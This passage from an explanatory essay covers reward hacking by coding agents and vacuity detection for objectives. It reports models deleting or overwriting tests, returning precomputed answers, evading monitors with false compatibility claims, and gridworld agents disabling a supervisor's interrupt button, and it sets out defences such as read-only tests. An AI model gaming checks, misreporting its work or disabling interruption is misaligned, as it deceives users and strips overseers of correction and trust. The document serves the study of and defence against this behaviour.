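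Counting removals may also miss cases where an agent overwrites the expected output instead. Most of the test files that OpenAI's Codex agent touched in the performance study were existing files that it modified, and most of those were regenerated *golden files*, which store the output a program should produce. Regenerating a golden file is appropriate when the output was meant to change. If it wasn't, the new file makes the program's current output correct by definition, which has the same result as deleting GenProg's target files, except that no file is missing for anyone to notice.

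### Wouldn't a model that understands the request behave better?

GenProg had a number to raise and no information about what sorting was for or what else the researchers wanted. Someone could fairly object that the warnings in the earlier sections apply to optimisers like that, and that a language model is different. It can explain that a programmer who asks for a passing test wants a working program, and it can give a sensible answer when asked what the programmer would still be missing if the test were gone. People don't add existence clauses to their instructions because the listener fills them in, and a model that understands the request as well as a colleague does could do the same. On this view, the problem should shrink as models improve.

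Among the Claude models that Zhong and colleagues tested, the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The improvement from one generation to the next was smaller for OpenAI's models, and across all the models in the study, the more capable ones generally cheated more.

The objection also depends on the assumption that a model which understands what someone wants will act on it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found cases in which o3 did not. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast calculation for a graphics processor. Its program found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a function needed for accurate timing. METR then asked o3 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

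However, METR asked the question after o3 had produced the plan, so the answers show that the model could recognise the violation, not that it had considered the user's intention beforehand. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were in line with the user's intention. METR also allows that models may treat such tests as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although the story was contrived enough that the model might have recognised it as false.

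The model o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of METR's tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program, which made loopholes easier to find.

In the impossible coding tasks, the instructions stated what the user wanted, so the agents didn't have to guess. The loosest instruction that Zhong and colleagues tried did make contradictory demands, because it asked the agent to follow the description *and* pass all the tests, and the agent couldn't do both. But another version asked only that the agent follow the description and leave the tests alone, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. However,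 the agents got a report of the failed tests after each attempt and had several more tries, which may have suggested to them that passing was what counted.

So a model can understand a request and still exploit a gap in the scoring. These results come from models released in 2025, and the percentages may not apply to later ones.

### What clearer instructions changed

Zhong and colleagues compared loose instructions with strict ones that told the agent to examine the tests critically and, if one was wrong, to stop and explain the fault rather than shape the code to pass it.

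| Model and tasks (conflicting versions) | Cheating with a looser instruction | Cheating with the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| o3, LiveCodeBench | above 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |

The same kind of instruction nearly eliminated cheating by one model on short puzzles but made little difference on large programs. METR tested four different instructions on o3 by adding them to the prompt for one task, including requests not to cheat and to solve the task in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 planned to cheat in most runs. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a small replication, reports that o3 cheated in all 10 runs of the original task. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, which compared five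 models in four scenarios, also found that o3 often cheated after being told not to.

Giving the model an alternative to cheating often worked better. In the main SWE-bench experiment, an agent had to keep going for a fixed number of turns even after noticing that the task was impossible. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate of cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The change was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1.

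Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found something similar with the empty file. When the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of made-up answers was below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%. The same approach helped less on their coding tasks with a faulty test. Forbidding the specific trick in each setting reduced cheating for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. But they point out that people writing instructions for real work seldom know in advance which trick to forbid.

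Giving a model the option to stop requires less foresight. The person writing the objective only has to anticipate that the thing described may turn out to be missing or impossible to satisfy, not how a model might get rid of the test or invent the article. But if reporting a problem scores as well as solving it, a model can avoid work by reporting problems that don't exist, so somebody has to check the reports.

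### What the reward favours and what the model has learned

When o3 cheated on METR's tasks, it received no reward for its score. METR notes this in a footnote and treats the cheating as evidence of what the model learned earlier, when training rewarded high scores on presumably similar tasks. The model still behaves in the ways that training favoured, whether or not anyone is rewarding it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the connection by comparing four pairs of models. The second model in each pair was the first with further training, including reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. In every pair, the second model exploited its instructions more often than the first, with increases ranging from 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, exploitation rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

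Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file, to have a chance to cheat. The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for the rest. The models may have exploited faulty rewards in training and carried the habit over, or they may have learned from sound rewards to push hard for whatever looks like success. Neither explanation requires a model to "want" reward the way a person wants money.

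The difference between what an objective rewards and what a trained model does matters when someone finds a flaw in the objective. Suppose a training program rewards an agent when all the remaining tests pass, and the agent learns to delete failing ones. Correcting the reward changes what further training reinforces, but it doesn't change copies of the agent already in use. Those may keep deleting tests even at a company that has its own copies of the tests, where deleting them gains the agent nothing. A model may also never delete a test, even though the reward would let it, because it never comes across that option.

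A developer could leave the reward unchanged and penalise the model whenever a second model, the monitor, catches it cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, so much of the cheating on SWE-bench's larger programs would have gone unpenalised. Some agents got past the monitor by claiming that the wrong behaviour was needed for compatibility with older versions.

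METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them. The fix for deleted tests is fairly simple. Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and restored the originals before scoring, so agents could gain nothing by changing them. Cheating fell most for Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on editing tests. Agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

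## How to tell whether a system passed because there was nothing to check

A coding agent can meet "every test passes" by repairing the program or by leaving no test that could fail, and it gets the same score either way. Engineers who verify computer chips ran into this problem in the 1990s and found a way to detect it using only a record of what happened and a slightly altered version of the objective.

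### Making a clause impossible to fulfil

When a run passes the earlier objective, "If the vase is on the table at noon, it must be on the shelf, unbroken, by one o'clock," the designer may want to know whether the part about the shelf affected the result. To find out, the designer can score the same run again as if no vase ever reaches the shelf. A conditional with an impossible "then" part is true only if its "if" part is false, so the run passes the altered objective exactly when the vase is not on the table at noon.

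| What happened | Original objective | Shelf made impossible | Did the shelf clause matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot carried the vase to the shelf after noon | pass | fail | yes |
| Robot sent the vase down the chute at 11:55 | pass | pass | no |
| Owner took the vase away before the robot started | pass | pass | no |

If a run passes both versions, the clause didn't affect the result. The robot doesn't have to repeat the run, because only the scoring changes.

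The test also works on objectives without an "if". For example, the designer can take "There is no broken vase in the room" and count every vase as broken, which turns the objective into "There is no vase in the room." A run that ends with an intact vase in the room passes the original but fails the altered version, while a run that ends with no vase in the room passes both.

In general, the designer replaces the clause with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole objective harder to meet. A clause in the "if" part usually becomes "true". Replacing "the vase is on the table at noon" with "true" leaves only the requirement that the vase be on the shelf, unbroken, by one o'clock. A run that still passes didn't depend on the condition being false.

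The test can't show who is responsible for an empty pass. In the table, the robot that threw the vase away gets the same result as one that never had a vase to move.

### Where the test came from

Hardware engineers use *model checkers*, programs that check every possible behaviour of a design against a rule such as "The chip acknowledges every request." A chip that never receives a request satisfies that rule, as the disconnected printer did. This kind of pass is called *antecedent failure*. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, credit the name to Beatty and Bryant (1994), who verified the circuit of an existing 16-bit processor in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*.

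A model checker prints a counterexample for engineers to study when a design breaks a rule, but most print no evidence when a design passes, as Kupferman and Vardi pointed out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003).

In 1997, Beer and three colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa proposed an automatic check for vacuous passes. They reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. The figure comes from one laboratory's work on new hardware, so we can't infer from it how often trained agents pass this way.

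Their definition of vacuity was broader than the test above. A clause is irrelevant if the design still passes no matter which formula replaces it. Nobody could try every formula, but if the clause appears only once, testing the hardest replacement is enough, because a design that passes with that one passes with all the others. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a wider range of specifications.

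A clause that appears more than once can give misleading results. Take the rule "Either the vase is certain to be on the shelf tomorrow, or it is certain not to be." In a model that contains only a vase whose future is settled, the rule passes whatever replaces "the vase is on the shelf", so the clause looks irrelevant. If the model also includes a coin toss, replacing the clause with "the coin lands heads" makes the rule fail, so the clause now counts as relevant, though nothing about the vase has changed. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition that such additions can't affect. Checking it takes much more computation in general, but for several common kinds of formula it is no harder than ordinary model checking.

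Some specifications are so weak that no system could fail them. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that a specification passes vacuously in every system exactly when some simpler version of it means the same thing, so a tool can look for this fault without examining any system.

Even people trained in logic write specifications like this. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) asked people to turn English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that a vehicle's speed should exceed 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One participant trained in formal logic wrote "if" instead of "and", so the formula meant that at some moment in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. Every car satisfies this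 formula, whether it stays parked or drives at 120 throughout.

Dokhanchi and colleagues built a program that catches such formulas. It also checks recordings of test runs for vacuous passes, so the method can be used without a complete model of the system.

Commercial tools now include similar checks. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the documentation for a tool that verifies blockchain programs, describes a check that removes a rule's conditions and tests whether its assertion could ever be false. The documentation also gives an example in which every possible input makes the program abort before reaching the assertion, so the assertion can never fail.

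### A score for a trained policy

A model checker examines one fixed design. A trained agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and the same policy can pass one run by delivering the vase and the next by getting rid of it. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, therefore measures how often a clause matters:

$$V = 1 - \frac{\text{passing runs in which the clause mattered}}{\text{passing runs}}$$

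Suppose a half-trained robot passes 80 of 100 runs, and the shelf clause mattered in 20 of those passes. Its *vacuity score* is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, so in three quarters of its successes it never had to deliver a vase. Dividing by all 100 runs would give 0.8, but that would count the 20 failures as vacuous passes. The score is undefined for a policy that never passes.

A clause that every pass requires always scores 0. For example, "There is an unbroken vase in the room" can't be met if nothing counts as "unbroken", so the word matters in every run that passes. A score of 0 for such a clause is therefore no evidence that the robot behaved well.

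A high score doesn't always indicate a fault either. In one of Bacchiani's tasks, an agent has to bring coffee and mail to an office, in either order. Once it chooses an order, the clause about the other order has no effect. Each clause had no effect in about half of the learned policies, as an either-or objective allows.

### Chosen by the learner or forced by the surroundings

The owner may be responsible for some of the robot's vacuous passes. To separate these from the robot's own, Bacchiani calculates an *environmental floor*, the lowest vacuity score that any policy could have while still passing at the rate the evaluator requires. The surroundings don't explain any part of a policy's score above that floor.

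Suppose the 100 runs went like this:

- in 40, the owner had taken the vase away before the robot started, so the robot passed automatically;
- in 20, the robot sent the vase down the chute before noon and passed;
- in 20, it delivered the vase and passed;
- in 20, it left the vase on the table and failed.

Its score is 60/80 = 0.75, as before. A robot that always carried the vase when there was one would make 60 attempts and succeed in about 54 of them, given the 0.1 risk of breakage. It would also pass the 40 runs without a vase, so its score would be 40/94, or about 0.43. No policy can score lower, so the remaining 0.32 comes from how this robot behaves.

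In *Finding Environment Guarantees*, Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel looked for a related problem in software, where a component is correct only because of the model of its environment.

A computer can calculate the floor exactly in a small grid, but in a real building the designer can only estimate it, for instance by recording how often the owner takes the vase when the robot is switched off.

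### What agents did in small grids

Bacchiani measured vacuity in FrozenLake, a standard puzzle in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. In this version, an agent that steps on an activation square must later visit a reset square, and this duty is the clause under study. One route to the goal crosses the activation square, and another equally short route does not.

Three groups of 50 agents learned the task, each group with a different reward. The *task reward* did not depend on the specification. The *sparse reward* came only at the end of a run, if the run had satisfied the whole specification. The *shaped reward* added signals during the run about how much of the specification was still unfulfilled.

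The floor was 0, because an agent could do equally well by stepping on the activation square and then resetting. Bacchiani compared each policy's vacuity score with the average for other learned policies that passed about as often and earned about as much task reward:

| Reward | Average difference from similar policies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
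| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

The reset clause went untriggered more often for agents with the sparse reward than for comparable agents, and less often for agents with the shaped reward. The result for the task reward could be due to chance.

Bacchiani also proves that the sparse and shaped rewards have exactly the same best policies, so the difference between those two groups must come from the path that learning took. A designer who examined only the scores for finished runs could not have predicted it.

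The evidence for this effect is thin, because it comes from one task in one preprint. Bacchiani repeated the FrozenLake training with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with different learning settings and with a second learning algorithm, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. But the agents were simple ones that store a separate value for each action in each situation, and a language model doesn't learn that way. The agents also walked around the activation square rather than removing anything.

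In the Taxi task, an agent picks up and drops off a passenger. If it enters a maintenance warning, it must then visit a maintenance point. Five agents trained with each reward, and all 15 avoided the warning, so none showed whether it would make the visit. Bacchiani attributes this to the environment and advises against giving the learner credit for the maintenance requirement. But that attribution requires only that all the learners behave alike, which doesn't prove that they had no alternative.

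The closest case to removal is the Safe Interruptibility grid, where an agent can press a button that stops a supervisor from being able to interrupt it. With the task reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button and failed the specification, which forbids pressing it. If the specification had been only "If the supervisor interrupts the agent, it stops", pressing the button would have satisfied it vacuously. With the sparse and shaped rewards, none of the agents pressed the button, and they satisfied the specification in half their runs, the most that grid allows.

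### Why retraining without the clause proves little

Bacchiani proves that a designer can't always tell whether a clause matters by weakening it, training a new robot and looking for a change in behaviour. Suppose every run that satisfies a strong specification also satisfies a weak one, and some policy always satisfies the strong one. If the reward depends only on whether a run satisfies the specification, that policy earns the maximum reward under both, so the new robot may behave just as the old one did.

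Suppose a perfectly careful robot learns from "The vase must be on the shelf, unbroken, by one o'clock." The designer then adds "if it is on the table at noon" and trains another robot. Delivering the vase every time is still one of the best policies, so the new robot may well do that. The designer might conclude that the condition is safe, but the learner has only settled on one of several equally good policies. If the new robot used the chute instead, that could also be luck. Counting effort can make one of these policies better than the others, as it does for the robot that loses 0.05 by using the chute, but the theorem doesn't cover rewards that count effort.

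The problem also occurs outside invented examples. Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications for reinforcement learning, with 4,526 places where a tester might weaken part of a specification. Only 631 of those places passed a first screening. Many of the others failed because weakening two different parts gave the same formula, so a tester couldn't trace a change in behaviour to either part.

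A better test is to compare two objectives that no single policy can satisfy. In FrozenLake, Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the activation square and 50 to avoid it, and every agent learned its objective. A statistical measure of how differently the two groups moved around the grid was 0.618, whereas random variation would rarely push it above 0.026.

### Checks for any evaluator

Most evaluators aren't written as logical formulas, so the impossible-clause test won't always apply. A tester can still use the ideas behind it, and the checks that take the least work don't require a trained agent.

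One check is to score an agent that does nothing. A robot that never moves meets "There is no broken vase in the room", which shows that the objective doesn't require the vase to reach the shelf. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, this check alone would have revealed the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. But doing nothing is sometimes the correct behaviour, so somebody has to look at which items the idle agent passed. The check also misses every trick that requires action. An idle robot fails "If the vase is on the table at noon, it must be on the shelf by one", but a robot can still meet this objective by sending the vase down the chute before noon. It is therefore worth scoring a second crude agent, one that deletes everything it has permission to delete.

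The tester can also edit outcomes by hand and score the results. Suppose a program fails one of its 15 tests. The table shows what three simple measures return after different edits to the tests, with the program unchanged.

| Edit | "Every test passes" | Share of tests that pass | Number of tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not met | 14/15 | 15 |
| Delete the failing test | met | 14/14 | 14 |
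| Swap it for one that always passes | met | 15/15 | 15 |
| Duplicate the 14 passing tests | not met | 28/29 | 29 |
| Delete all the tests | met | 0/0 | 0 |

Duplicating the passing tests raises the pass rate from 93% to 97% without fixing anything. The tester would also delete the vase after it breaks, to find out whether the evaluator rewards selective removal.

The tester should change the room or the files themselves, then run the result through the whole scoring system, including the code that catches errors and fills in a default. If the evaluator keeps its own record of the vase, deleting that record won't show how the system scores a room where the vase is gone but the record remains. The check still covers only the edits someone thought of. It shows what score an outcome would get, not whether an agent can or is likely to produce it.

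During training and afterwards, the evaluator should report how many things it checked along with the results. "All tests passed" becomes "14 of 14 passed; there were 15 at the start." The clinic's report becomes "mean score 8.33, from 3 of the original 5 patients." Someone reading either line would know to ask about the missing items. As the table shows, the count stays at 15 when an agent swaps the failing test for an easy one, so the evaluator has to compare the tests with the originals to catch the swap. A count can also fall for good reasons, as when a programmer removes an obsolete test.

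A sample of runs can miss a rare trick. If a robot gets rid of the vase in 3% of its runs, a tester who watches 100 runs has about a 5% chance of never seeing it.

The last check is to make the condition arise. Bacchiani recommends this for any policy with a high vacuity score, since nobody has seen how it behaves when the clause applies. The tester can start the robot at noon with the vase on the table, put an agent on the activation square, or send visitors to ring the bell that the door-opening robots are supposed to answer. A failure doesn't prove that the robot had been avoiding the condition, because it may never have practised handling it.

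A robot that delivers the vase when the chute is locked may still prefer the chute when it's open, so the tester needs runs of both kinds. Under "There is no broken vase in the room", a robot that uses the chute only for broken vases passes every run with the chute open but fails about one in ten with it locked. An honest robot fails about one in ten either way, so it has only about a 4% chance of passing 30 out of 30 runs with the chute open. If a robot does pass all 30 but leaves broken vases in the room when the chute is locked, that is good evidence that it has been using the chute.

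That comparison works only for ways out that the tester knows about and can close. If the robot has also learned to push the pieces out of a window, it will still pass when the chute is locked. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently in one, as the digital organisms did when they stopped copying themselves in the test environment. The forced runs should therefore look as much like ordinary work as possible.
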